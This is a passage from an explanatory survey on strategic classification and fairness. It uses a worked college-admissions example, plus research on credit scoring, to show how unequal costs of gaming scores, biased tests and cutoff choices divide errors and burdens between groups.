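| $4x$ and $10x$ (linear) | Anything from 0.60 to 0.75 | 15% in total, split between A and B |
| $4x^2$ and $10x^2$ (convex) | 0.71 | 13% of B wrongly rejected |
| $4\sqrt{x}$ and $10\sqrt{x}$ (concave) | 0.65 | 19% of A wrongly accepted |

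Convex costs seem natural for an exam, since the hardest questions take the most practice. Follower counts may be the opposite, since popular accounts attract new followers more easily. When costs are convex, the college's most accurate cutoff judges A perfectly, and all its mistakes hurt B. In the same paper, subsidising B's manipulation can leave both groups worse off because the college is free to move the cutoff.

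### Several features

Hu and colleagues note that universities in Australia, Brazil and China often admit students on a single exam score alone. Colleges elsewhere usually combine several features, such as exam results and essays, and the same pattern of errors appears there if manipulation costs are linear.

Suppose the college scores applicants by a weighted sum of their features, where feature $i$ has weight $g_i$ and costs $c_i$ to raise by one unit. An applicant who needs a higher score will work only on the feature with the largest $g_i / c_i$, since it raises the score most per unit of cost. If features tie for the largest ratio, the applicant can work on any combination of them.

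Suppose a college gives an exam a weight of 0.6 and an essay a weight of 0.4. Raising the exam score by one unit costs members of group A 4 and members of group B 10, while raising the essay score by one unit costs them 2 and 8. Per unit of cost, members of A add 0.6 / 4 = 0.15 to their total score through the exam and 0.4 / 2 = 0.20 through the essay, so they pay for help with the essay. Members of B add 0.06 through the exam and 0.05 through the essay, so they prepare for the exam. At a cost of 1, a member of A can therefore raise the total score by 0.20 and a member of B by only 0.06. Two equally skilled applicants may submit quite different applications, and the college can't tell how each was produced because it sees only the applications.

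The best single rule still never wrongly rejects a qualified member of A or wrongly accepts an unqualified member of B. To see why, note that each group has a perfect rule, which raises the required total by exactly the amount its members can gain. The cost condition makes A's perfect rule at least as strict as B's, so anyone who meets A's also meets B's. If a rule wrongly rejects a qualified member of A, we can correct this by also accepting everyone who meets A's perfect rule. This change lets in no unqualified member of A, and none of B either, because everyone it adds also meets B's perfect rule. The original rule was therefore not the best available. A similar argument rules out wrongly accepting members of B.

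The college can choose its weights, so it could rely on a feature that candidates can't change, such as last year's grades. But if that feature measures skill poorly, relying on it causes other mistakes.

### Adding a biased test

In the worked example so far, the honest score has equalled skill. Suppose instead that the test understates the skill of everyone in B by 0.1. If nobody manipulates and the college sets a cutoff of 0.5, members of A need a skill of 0.5 and members of B need 0.6. The college accepts 50% of A and 40% of B, a ratio of 0.80.

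When candidates can manipulate their scores and the cutoff is 0.70, members of B need an honest score of 0.60, which now requires a skill of 0.70. Only 30% of them get in, compared with 55% of A.

| Problem | Cutoff | Skill A needs | Skill B needs | Ratio of acceptance rates | Qualified B rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased test | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Unequal manipulation costs | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 20% |
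| Both | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 40% |

The two harms add up in false rejections. The ratio of acceptance rates falls slightly below 0.58, the product of the two separate ratios, because each problem takes ten percentage points off B's acceptance rate and the second ten points are a larger share of what remains.

The harms compound for an individual because the bias creates a shortfall that members of B can make up only at their higher manipulation cost. This shortfall is 0.10, the most that a member of B can gain through manipulation. With a cutoff of 0.70, an applicant from A with a skill of 0.70 gets in without spending anything, while an equally skilled applicant from B has to spend as much as the place is worth.

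The bias also makes the college's problem harder. A member of B with an honest score of 0.40 is now qualified, so the perfect cutoff for B drops to 0.50 while the one for A stays at 0.75. At every cutoff in this wider range, from 0.50 to 0.75, the wrongly accepted share of A and the wrongly rejected share of B add up to 25%, compared with 15% without the bias.

### Other ways to model a biased test

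Hu and colleagues represent bias by setting a lower honest score at which members of B count as qualified. They stress that this describes the test and does not mean that the groups differ in ability. The approach is convenient, but it leaves no room for luck, because the honest score determines who is qualified within each group. It can therefore represent a test that is systematically wrong about B, but not one that is merely less informative about B.

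Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, separate these two possibilities. In their model, skill has the same bell curve in both groups, and each part of an application equals skill plus an error. The error can have a different average for each group, which is bias in the usual sense, and a different variance, which is noise. Their school knows all of this and may take group membership into account. With a single score $\theta$, its best estimate of an applicant's skill is

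$$\hat q = m + \frac{v}{v + v_g}\,(\theta - b_g - m),$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of skill, $b_g$ is the average error for group $g$, and $v_g$ is the variance of the error. The school subtracts $b_g$, so the systematic bias disappears completely. It can't subtract the noise. All it can do is pull each estimate towards the mean, and it has to pull harder for the group with noisier scores.

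Suppose that skill has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the error has a standard deviation of 5 in A and 10 in B. The school accepts everyone whose estimated skill is at least 60. After it has removed the bias, a score of 70 gives an estimate of 66 for a member of A and 60 for a member of B. About 13% of A and 8% of B get in, so B's acceptance rate is 0.60 times A's, even though the groups are equally skilled and nobody has manipulated their score. An applicant with a true skill of 65 has a 69% chance of acceptance in A and a 31% chance in B.

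The two models also differ on which group's accepted members are more skilled. In the worked example, with a cutoff of 0.70 and an unbiased test, accepted members of B have an average skill of 0.80 and accepted members of A have an average of 0.725, because members of B needed more skill to reach the cutoff. Garg and colleagues prove that accepted members of the noisier group are instead less skilled, on average, than accepted members of the other. A college that finds its disadvantaged students doing slightly worse than the rest therefore can't conclude that it was too lenient with them, because it may have been unable to tell which applicants were the strongest.

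A third approach shrinks scores in proportion to their true values. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a hiring committee whose implicit bias distorts its estimates of one group's potential. *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2020) sets the observed value at $\beta$ times the true value, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and multiplies the factors for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. This bias takes the most points from the strongest candidates. With $\beta = 0.8$, a member of B with a skill of 0.5 loses 0.1, as in the worked example, but one with a skill of 0.9 loses 0.18. The perfect cutoff for B would still be 0.50, but at a cutoff of 0.70, members of B would need a skill of 0.75 instead of 0.70.

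In *Bias in Evaluation Processes*, Celis, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested how well such models fit real scores, including those from the 2009 entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. They took the advantaged group's scores as the true distribution of ability, applied each kind of bias to it, and compared the result with the disadvantaged group's scores. They measured the mismatch on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Proportional bias left a mismatch of 0.14 for groups defined by birth category and 0.07 for gender, while added noise left 0.10 and 0.08. Their own model, which combines noise with a reluctance to overestimate people, left a mismatch of 0.09 for birth category, slightly better than either simpler model, and 0.07 for gender, the same as proportional bias.

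A good fit shows only that a formula can reproduce the gap. Celis and colleagues assume that both groups have the same true ability, so their comparison counts any difference in preparation as bias. The gap at kindergarten entry suggests that this assumption is doubtful for exams taken at 18.

### Tests in sequence

Many employers and colleges screen applicants in stages instead of making one combined decision, and an applicant who has passed one stage no longer has to meet its requirements. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can make manipulation easier.

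Cohen and colleagues give an example with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which could stand for boldness and caution. The first interviewer likes caution and marks down boldness, passing applicants with $4x_2 - 3x_1 \ge 1$. The second wants boldness and passes those with $x_1 \ge 1$. An unqualified applicant starts at zero on both features, and the cost of changing is the distance moved. To satisfy both interviewers at once, the applicant would have to reach 1 on both features, which costs $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. But if the interviews come one after the other, the applicant can show a caution of 0.25 at the first and then raise boldness to 1 for the second, which costs only 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Cohen and colleagues call this zig-zagging, and prove that for some pairs of tests, the ratio between the two costs can be arbitrarily large.

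Zig-zagging helps an applicant only when the tests reward conflicting changes. If raising a feature never hurts on any test, an applicant who initially fails all the tests saves nothing by taking them one at a time. Most exams meet this condition. Credit scoring sometimes doesn't, since a borrower can raise a score by carrying some balance on a card but lower it by coming too close to the limit.

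Giving tests in sequence rather than all at once can either remove or create a gap between groups with unequal manipulation budgets. Cohen and colleagues briefly consider two groups with budgets of 1.25 and 1.41, and write that only the group with the larger budget can zig-zag, which means changing to pass one test and then changing again to pass the next. By their own figures, however, zig-zagging in this example requires only about 1.24, so both groups can do it. Testing in sequence would then remove a gap that testing everything at once creates, but only by letting unqualified people from both groups through. With budgets of 1.2 and 1.3, testing in sequence would instead create a gap, because neither group could pass both tests at once and only the group with the larger budget could pass them in sequence.

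An employer who wants no false acceptances can raise the cutoff on every test by the full amount that applicants can spend on manipulation. Cohen and colleagues prove that, among linear rules that accept nobody unqualified, this one accepts the largest number of qualified people. It accepts more of them when the tests are given in sequence than when they are given all at once, because qualified applicants can zig-zag too. But if the groups have different amounts to spend, the employer has to raise the cutoffs by the richer group's amount, and qualified members of the poorer group may no longer be able to reach them. This is the same choice as a cutoff of 0.75 in the worked example.

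### Testing the assumptions

Hu and colleagues assume that the college knows both groups' costs, the distribution of their honest scores and the level at which each group is qualified. They argue that the college need not know the qualification levels, since it could estimate them from past cases. Costs are harder to estimate because admissions files don't record what a point cost the applicant's family. If the college in the worked example believed that members of A could gain 0.35 instead of 0.25, it might set a cutoff of 0.85 and reject qualified applicants from both groups. Errors would then no longer divide neatly between the groups, though B would still suffer more. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) proves that a decision-maker who relies on a guessed cost function has no general guarantee of accuracy without further assumptions about how good the guess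 is and how candidates are distributed.

Manipulation costs may also change over time in response to the decision rule. A demanding exam cutoff, for instance, could attract more tutors and so make coaching cheaper for families who live near them. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, find that a decision-maker who plans for such changes curbs gaming better over time.

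Applicants in the basic model know the rule exactly. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) instead gives them a noisy estimate of how much each feature counts. Its applicants want as high a score as possible and face no cutoff, so its findings don't transfer directly. If applicants take the estimate at face value, the average score gap between the groups stays the same, but the low-cost group can end up worse off than the other after subtracting manipulation costs, because it makes large changes that turn out not to matter. In one example, with true weights of 1 and 0.5, the paper's formula implies that this happens when the error in each weight has a standard deviation above about 0.67. Applicants who allow for the error by relying partly on their prior beliefs waste less effort, and the gap between groups is then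 often smallest when the rule is only partly transparent.

These results assume that both groups are equally well informed, which is optimistic. In the model in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021), people work out the decision rule from what they see among their peers, and the less two groups' information overlaps, the more unequally they can improve. Some groups may even become less qualified, although the decision-maker chose the rule to maximize improvement. A published exam cutoff is easy to understand, so ignorance of the rule probably matters little for exams like this. Many Black, Hispanic and Native American SAT-takers make their first attempt late, which suggests that knowing how to prepare and when to sit the exam matters more.

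Calling these outcomes mistakes depends on the assumption that manipulation adds no skill. If every point gained in the worked example were real learning, the college could set a cutoff of 0.50 and make no errors, because everyone who reached it would be qualified. It would still accept 75% of A and only 60% of B. Hu and colleagues suggest that such cases may be even more troubling than gaming, because the gap looks justified.

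Competition for a fixed number of places can make the gap between groups much larger. In *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*, Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022) study candidates whose effort raises their real quality. Effort $m$ costs $C m^2 / 2$, where $C$ is larger for the disadvantaged group. The decision-maker accepts a fixed share of candidates, each of whom receives a reward $S$. When $S$ is large, a candidate gives up once the cutoff exceeds about $\sqrt{2S/C}$. If $C$ is 4 for the advantaged group and 10 for the disadvantaged group, the advantaged group keeps trying up to a cutoff about 58% higher.

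Competition among candidates raises the cutoff, and the group with higher costs drops out first. If half of the candidates are advantaged and there are places for 10% of all candidates, the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate tends to zero as the reward grows. With places for 75%, it tends to one half, and all of the advantaged group get in. Differences in noise, which drive the results of Garg and colleagues, matter when rewards are small, but not in the limit of large rewards once costs differ. Real rewards lie in between, so the complete exclusion of a group is an extreme case.

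Hu and colleagues' result holds for any distribution of honest scores in each group, so a real gap in preparation would change the number of errors but not their direction. The direction does depend on the test not being biased in B's favour. If the test overstated B's skill by 0.2 in the worked example, the perfect cutoff for B would be 0.80, above A's 0.75, and the college would wrongly accept members of B and wrongly reject members of A. Friedman and colleagues found that less advantaged students at Ivy-Plus colleges earned no better grades than others with the same scores. This gives little reason to expect a large bias against less advantaged students at those colleges, though it doesn't show that the test favours them.

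The division of errors also assumes that everyone in a group faces the same costs, but some members of A are poor or badly advised. In the worked example, a member of A with a skill of 0.55 who faced B's costs would also be shut out by a cutoff of 0.70. A member of B with a generous relative might get in with a skill of 0.45. The result is about people with high and low costs, and it describes social groups only to the extent that group membership predicts costs.

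The college in Hu and colleagues' model can accept any number of applicants, but most selective colleges have a fixed number of places. *Strategic Ranking* (2021) finds that when applicants compete for limited places, disadvantaged applicants have to put in more effort for the same chance of admission. In the worked example, half of all applicants are qualified. If the groups are of equal size and the college has exactly enough places for the qualified applicants, competition sets the cutoff at 0.675. The college then wrongly accepts 7.5% of A and wrongly rejects 7.5% of B, so each unqualified member of A it accepts takes a place that would otherwise have gone to a qualified member of B.

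## Who pays when the bar is raised against manipulation

An applicant can lose out even when the college judges them correctly. The qualified student with an honest score of 60, for example, had to spend as much as a place was worth to reach a cutoff of 70. A count of wrong decisions leaves out this harm. Milli and colleagues measure it as social burden, the average cost a qualified candidate would have to bear to be accepted. The cost is zero for those who already meet the cutoff. The burden gap is group B's burden minus group A's.

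In the running example, qualified applicants have honest scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. At a cutoff of 0.70, 40% of them fall short, by 0.10 on average, so the average shortfall among all qualified applicants is 0.04. If a place is worth 1, raising a score costs 4 per unit in A and 10 per unit in B, so the burden is 0.16 for A and 0.40 for B. For any cutoff $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1, the average shortfall is $(\sigma - 0.5)^2$. The following results use this formula and assume groups of equal size.

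| Cutoff | Applicants misjudged | Burden on A | Burden on B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 17.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 7.5% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.65 | 7.5% | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| 0.70 | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 7.5% | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

At a cutoff of 0.60, the college accepts every qualified applicant in both groups, but B's burden is two and a half times A's. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) argues more generally that accepting equal shares of each group's qualified members doesn't guarantee a small burden gap, so a method for equalising burdens has to target them directly.

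### Why more accuracy means more burden

The naive cutoff, 0.50 in the example, is the one that would be best if nobody manipulated. Milli and colleagues prove that any rule more accurate than the naive cutoff also imposes a higher burden. In their model, an applicant's features give a probability of being qualified, and the naive rule accepts anyone whose probability is at least one half. Moving to features with a higher probability costs more, and moving to a lower one is free. As with separable costs, every rule therefore works like a single cutoff, in this case on the probability of being qualified.

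Lowering the cutoff below the naive one can't improve accuracy, because everyone it adds is more likely to be unqualified than qualified. Any improvement therefore requires a higher cutoff. A higher cutoff is never easier to reach, and one that improves accuracy must be harder to reach for some qualified people. This is because accuracy changes only if some candidates can no longer reach the cutoff, and the model assumes that candidates with any given set of features have some chance of being qualified.

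But a higher burden doesn't always improve accuracy. When the cutoff in the table rises from 0.60 to 0.75, both groups' burdens grow more than sixfold, while the college misjudges the same number of applicants. A college that considered these cutoffs equally accurate would choose 0.60 if it gave any weight to burden.

### How the gap between groups grows

Milli and colleagues prove two theorems about the gap. The one on unequal costs assumes that qualified members of both groups have the same distribution of features, but that every change costs a member of B $\kappa$ times as much as a member of A, with $\kappa > 1$. Each qualified member of B then faces $\kappa$ times the cost of a member of A with the same features, so

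$$\text{burden gap} = \kappa \times \text{A's burden} - \text{A's burden} = (\kappa - 1) \times \text{A's burden}.$$

In the running example, $\kappa$ is 10 / 4 = 2.5, so the gap is always 1.5 times A's burden. Raising the cutoff can't reduce A's burden, so it can't reduce the gap either.

A policy that treats everyone alike can still burden one group more than another. Milli and colleagues cite research on universities that let new parents of either sex stop the tenure clock for a year. The gap between men's and women's tenure rates grew, and the suggested explanation is that women did more of the childcare while men got more research done.

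The theorem on unequal features covers biased tests. Both groups pay the same costs, but qualified members of B tend to look less qualified than those of A. With a constant cost of $\alpha$ per unit of score, the gap at a cutoff of $\sigma$ is

$$\alpha \int_0^{\sigma} \big[F_B(s) - F_A(s)\big]\, ds,$$

where $F_B(s)$ and $F_A(s)$ are the shares of each group's qualified members who score below $s$. The difference in brackets is positive when B is at a disadvantage, so a higher cutoff adds more to the gap. The theorem also covers many costs that are not constant, including smooth separable ones.

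Suppose that the test in the running example understates B's skill by 0.1, but both groups pay 4 per unit. B then has a burden of 0.04 even at the naive cutoff, where A has none. At a cutoff of 0.70, B's burden is 0.36, which is 0.20 more than A's.

Milli and colleagues expect the two disadvantages to compound, although neither theorem covers both at once. They do compound in this example. With the biased test and a cost of 10 per unit, B's burden at a cutoff of 0.70 is 0.90 and the gap is 0.74, whereas the gaps from unequal costs alone (0.24) and from the biased test alone (0.20) add up to 0.44. At a cutoff of 0.75, B's burden rises to 1.225, more than the place is worth.

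### Costs that nobody pays

The burden can exceed the value of a place because it includes applicants who would give up. At a cutoff of 0.70 with an unbiased test, qualified members of B actually spend less on average than qualified members of A (0.10 versus 0.16), because a fifth of B's qualified members can't afford to reach the cutoff and don't try.

Milli and colleagues prefer social burden because it doesn't depend on how people respond to the rule. They also consider the average net benefit to qualified candidates, which is the value of the places they get minus what they spend. By that measure, a gap remains but doesn't necessarily keep growing. In the running example, the gap is 0.14 at a cutoff of 0.70 and 0.15 at 0.75. It stays at 0.15 for every higher cutoff because both groups then lose places at the same rate. The claim that stricter cutoffs always widen the gap therefore depends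 partly on counting costs that people avoid by giving up.

Giving up is also a harm. Milli and colleagues worry that a large gap will keep equally qualified members of B from applying, and that those who get in may start out behind, for instance because they have loans to repay.

### The credit-score study

Milli and colleagues illustrated their theorems with the 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 mentioned earlier. Hardt, Price and Srebro had prepared the data for *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Milli and colleagues rescaled the scores from a range of 300 to 850 to a range of 0 to 100. A borrower counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620, or 58 on the new scale, for prime-rate loans. At this cutoff, the default rate was 18% by that broad definition,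 but only about 2% on individual new loans.

In the data, Black borrowers who repaid had lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, and the probability of repayment rose with the score. Milli and colleagues assumed manipulation costs rather than measuring them. They gave each extra point a constant cost and tried several values for it, then tried several ratios of Black borrowers' costs to white borrowers'. The gap grew with the cutoff in every case, and it grew faster when each point cost more or the ratio was larger. The theorem on unequal features already implies this growth, given the observed scores and constant costs. The study therefore shows that the theorem's condition on scores held in real data, but it doesn't test how borrowers behave.

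The scores give some reason to doubt that borrowers behaved as assumed. If borrowers had known the cutoff and responded perfectly, many would have scored exactly 620 and none just below it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) point out in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that the distribution has no such jump, though they acknowledge that lenders may have used different cutoffs and considered other information. The recorded scores also reflect anything borrowers had already done to raise them, so they are not honest scores in the model's sense.

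### The case for a lower cutoff

Milli and colleagues argue that decision-makers should often choose a cutoff between the naive one and the fully defensive one, which is the most accurate cutoff when everyone manipulates as well as they can. One of their examples is disaster relief, where the people who most need aid may find it very hard to change how they appear in the data. A strict rule would be cruel to them, but a naive rule would let others use up scarce supplies.

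Another reason for leniency is that people need time to learn how to manipulate a new rule. Milli and colleagues suggest raising the cutoff gradually as this knowledge spreads. They mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

Jagadeesan and colleagues extend the argument to any population in which nobody puts more into manipulation than acceptance is worth and nobody loses a place because the cutoff has fallen. Such a population can include people who never manipulate and people who do it badly. Under mild conditions, of all the assumptions a decision-maker could make about how such a population behaves, assuming that everyone responds perfectly leads to the highest cutoff and the highest burden.

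Suppose all applicants in the running example belong to A. The fully defensive cutoff is 0.75, with a burden of 0.25. But if more than half of the applicants at every skill level never manipulate, the most accurate cutoff falls to 0.50 and the burden disappears. Each increase above 0.50 would reject more people who are qualified and don't manipulate than people who are unqualified and do.

There is some evidence that people respond imperfectly to the rules used to classify them. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite a field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues, who paid participants if an app classified them as high earners. Participants who saw the app's exact formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but their responses varied widely. Those who didn't see it often failed to move in the right direction.

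A lower cutoff can also be stable without commitment, meaning that the decision-maker would have no reason to change it after seeing how candidates responded. Milli and colleagues find that the stable cutoffs form a range ending at the fully defensive cutoff. If everyone belongs to A and manipulates perfectly, the range runs from 0.625 to 0.75. At 0.625, half of the applicants who have raised their scores to the cutoff are qualified, so the college would gain nothing by rejecting them all. The burden is 0.0625, a quarter of what it is at 0.75, but the college wrongly accepts 12.5% of applicants.

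### What leniency costs

A lower cutoff also lets in more people who can easily manipulate their scores. In the running example, lowering the cutoff from 0.75 to 0.60 reduces B's burden by 0.525 and A's by 0.21, but it replaces wrongful rejections of candidates from B with wrongful acceptances of candidates from A.

Being wrongly accepted can leave some people worse off, such as borrowers who later default. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) studies programmes that help some participants and harm others, such as a subsidised credit-building scheme. Here too, a cutoff high enough to keep out everyone the programme would harm shuts out some people with high manipulation costs who would have benefited.

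Bong simulated three groups with different manipulation costs and compared four common cutoffs. The losses below are in units of programme benefit and exclude what applicants spent on manipulation.

| Aim of the cutoff | Cutoff | Loss from harmful acceptances | Loss from missed benefits | Largest average loss in any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0.135 | 0 | 0.168 |
| Smallest loss for the worst-off group | 0.625 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
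| Largest total benefit | 0.773 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| No harmful acceptances | 0.901 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.073 |

The naive cutoff does nearly ten times as much damage as the safest one. This supports a cutoff between the extremes but much closer to the defensive end. Counting manipulation costs would favour lower cutoffs, but Bong's results do not show by how much.

A college with a fixed number of places has less freedom to be lenient. In the running example, with just enough places for the qualified applicants, the competitive cutoff of 0.675 puts burdens of about 0.12 on A and 0.31 on B. If the college announced a lower cutoff, more applicants would pass than there are places. The case for leniency is therefore strongest where the number of acceptances is not limited, as with many loans and licences.

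### Keeping part of the rule secret

The trade-off between accuracy and burden also depends on whether candidates know the rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies a decision-maker who announces several possible rules and privately chooses one. For example, a firm could say that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. The paper assumes that candidates are cautious and make the effort to change only if this guarantees success under every announced rule, so the ambiguity discourages those who would have to learn both subjects.

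In one simulation, the best fully public rule judged 88.4% of candidates correctly, while a set of three possible rules judged 99.2% correctly with a lower burden. Adding possible rules to a fixed set cannot reduce the burden, so the improvement came from choosing the real rule and the decoys together.

The running example shows how much this relies on applicants' caution. Suppose the college says only that the cutoff will lie between 0.50 and 0.75, and secretly uses 0.50. Reaching 0.75 isn't worthwhile for any unqualified applicant, so none of them tries, and the college judges everyone in both groups correctly. But applicants who want guaranteed acceptance must do as much to raise their scores as under a public cutoff of 0.75, and many qualified applicants do so unnecessarily. The scheme would also fail once applicants learned that people with scores of 0.50 had been getting in.

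### When few institutions set the bar

A decision-maker that could detect manipulation would seem to have no reason to keep a high cutoff. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) examines this with a model of many lenders and borrowers who adapt to one another over time. Lenders choose a moderate or a harsh cutoff. Creditworthy borrowers either pay to raise their scores or leave them alone, while the others either fake a better score cheaply or improve at a higher cost. Harsh lenders accept only creditworthy borrowers who have paid. Strategies become more common when they do better than average.

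In the main simulation, when moderate lenders couldn't detect faking, every starting point led to lenders being harsh, creditworthy borrowers paying and other borrowers faking. When moderate lenders could detect it, 96% of starting points led to lenders being moderate, creditworthy borrowers paying nothing and other borrowers really improving.

These results assumed infinitely many lenders and borrowers. In *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (2026), Couto and colleagues used finite populations, in which players usually copy more successful peers but sometimes make mistakes. With 100 lenders and 200 borrowers, where half the borrowers were creditworthy, perfect detection again almost always led to the good outcome. With 10 lenders and 290 borrowers, the system spent about 14% of the time in the harsh state, even though moderate lenders could still detect all faking.

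A small group of lenders can all end up with a harsh policy by chance, because only a few have to switch. Creditworthy borrowers then start doing what it takes to meet the harsh standard, and the others go back to faking, since harsh lenders would reject them even if they improved. At that point a moderate lender does no better than a harsh one, because both accept all the creditworthy borrowers and reject the fakers. Since lenders are making no mistakes, they have no incentive to lower the bar.

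Having fewer lenders sometimes made the harsh state less common. When 80% of borrowers were creditworthy and moderate lenders couldn't detect faking, the harsh state was most common with about 30 lenders and less common with either more or fewer. The 14% figure depends on the chosen payoffs and on how often lenders and borrowers make mistakes, so it is not an estimate for any real credit market.

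Judging by the model, a manipulation-proof rule can still burden borrowers needlessly, and a regulator who checked only its accuracy would miss this. All borrowers in the model face the same costs, so it has no burden gap. If raising a score cost creditworthy members of B $\kappa$ times as much as those of A, the harsh state would create a gap of $\kappa - 1$ times A's cost. Any members of B whose cost exceeded the value of a loan would then stop applying.

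## Which unfairness is at issue, and what the law counts

Two people can both call a cutoff unfair and want to move it in opposite directions. In the running example, anyone with a skill of at least 0.5 is qualified, but members of A can raise their scores by up to 0.25 and members of B by only up to 0.10. A critic who objects to rejecting qualified members of B will ask for a cutoff of 0.60, while one who objects to accepting unqualified members of A will ask for 0.75. Other complaints would require other cutoffs, and discrimination law does not recognize some of those complaints.

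### Acceptance rates, errors and burden

The simplest complaint is that the college accepts a smaller share of group B. This complaint is strongest when the groups are equally skilled, as in the example, because a large gap in acceptance rates then can't reflect merit. It is also the easiest to check, because anyone with a list of decisions can compute the two rates. Counting errors is harder because it requires knowing who was qualified, and a college never learns how the people it rejected would have done. However, if one group is better prepared, a college can equalise the rates only by accepting unqualified candidates or rejecting qualified ones.

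A complaint about errors avoids that difficulty by comparing qualified members of A with qualified members of B, and unqualified with unqualified. A cutoff of 0.60 wrongly accepts 30% of the unqualified members of A, while a cutoff of 0.75 wrongly rejects 30% of the qualified members of B. Neither cutoff produces any other errors. No cutoff equalises both kinds of error unless it accepts everyone or no one, because members of B always need 0.15 more skill to get in. Someone who complains about errors therefore has to say which kind matters more. Wrongful rejection seems worse for applicants, but when places are limited, a wrongful acceptance also takes a place from somebody qualified.

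Some critics ask instead for predictive parity, which requires the same share of accepted people to be qualified in each group. At 0.60, 77% of accepted members of A are qualified, compared with 100% in B. At 0.75, the figure is 100% in both groups, so predictive parity holds even though some qualified members of B are rejected.

The complaint about burden also covers applicants whom the college judges correctly. At a cutoff of 0.70, an applicant with a skill of 0.60 gets in from either group, but the burden is 0.40 in A and 1.00, the whole value of the place, in B. Because this gap grows with the cutoff, a cutoff of 0.60 is better than 0.75 in terms of burden, and 0.50 is better than both.

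### Desert

Beyhaghi and colleagues base fairness on desert, arguing that a more skilled student deserves a better chance of admission than a less skilled one, regardless of how much effort either can make. Giving the less skilled student the better chance is, in their view, more unfair the more the two differ in skill. A college that could see skill directly would admit everyone above the level it required, so no rejected student would be more skilled than an admitted one. In the running example, with a cutoff of 0.70, a member of B with a skill of 0.59 can be rejected while a member of A with a skill of 0.46 is admitted.

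They leave open how to measure this unfairness, but suggest that the college's own objective would do. Each admission counts as the student's skill minus the level required, so wrongly accepting someone with a skill of 0.49 hardly matters, while accepting someone with 0.35 matters a good deal. For a cutoff $\sigma$ between 0.60 and 0.75, the loss compared with a college that sees skill is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 - \sigma)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma - 0.60)^2,$$

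where the first term comes from wrongful acceptances in A and the second from wrongful rejections in B. It is smallest at 0.675, where it is half as large as at either end. A simple count of mistakes gave the college no reason to prefer any of these cutoffs. Desert favours the middle one because it keeps the mistakes to people close to the line.

An advantage of this view is that it also covers poor members of A, because it doesn't depend on group membership. It is also convenient for the college, which is fair by this measure as long as it selects as well as it can. It doesn't count what students spend to get in. Its main weakness is that it takes skill as given. If money helped build that skill, rewarding skill regardless of budget still favors students who had more money.

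### Similar applicants, different results

Individual fairness is the requirement that similar people receive similar treatment. It compares pairs of applicants rather than group averages. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, write it as a limit on how quickly the chance of acceptance can change from one applicant to the next:

$$|P(x_1) - P(x_2)| \le M \, \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert,$$

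where $P(x)$ is the chance of acceptance for someone who starts with features $x$, the right side measures how far apart the two applicants are, and $M$ is a constant. They set a similar limit on differences in what applicants spend. They then prove that a fixed cutoff breaks both limits, however large $M$ is, as long as some applicants can't afford to reach it and others can.

The running example shows why. At a cutoff of 0.70, a member of A with a skill of 0.449 gives up, spends nothing and gets no place, while a member of A with 0.451 spends 0.996 and gets in. If we choose pairs ever closer to 0.45, one on each side, their difference in skill shrinks towards zero, but their outcomes still differ by 1 and their spending by close to 1. No constant multiple of the difference in skill can therefore bound the difference in outcome or spending for every pair.

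The proof assumes that any difference in features makes at least a proportional difference to the applicant's overall score. This assumption is natural when the score is the only feature, but it can't hold for applications with several features, since different combinations can add up to the same total. The argument doesn't need it, because the jump requires only similar applicants on either side of the line.

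Even without manipulation, a cutoff separates near-identical applicants. Manipulation lowers the dividing line for members of A from 0.70 to 0.45 and adds the jump in spending. But it also weakens the complaint of unfairness in one respect, because the applicant with 0.451 spends 0.996 on a place worth 1 and ends up only 0.004 better off than the one who gave up. Someone who cares about net benefit would see a good deal of waste but almost no unfairness between these two.

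Satisfying a group criterion doesn't guarantee individual fairness. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, prove that a rule can meet a constraint on groups' acceptance rates and still give opposite decisions to two very similar people. They also point out that if applicants are promised individual fairness, and so expect similar people to get similar decisions, they have a reason to copy someone who got in, for example by imitating the structure of a successful CV. Applicants who know many successful people would presumably find this easier.

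Lv and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which any two applicants within a set distance of each other must get the same decision. Taken literally, this would force a college with applicants all along the scale to accept everyone or no one, because each applicant must get the same decision as the next one along. Zuo and Khalili's gradual version is more practical, but it requires a lottery that gives some applicants a chance of admission between 0 and 1.

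The complaints rank three cutoffs in the running example as follows.

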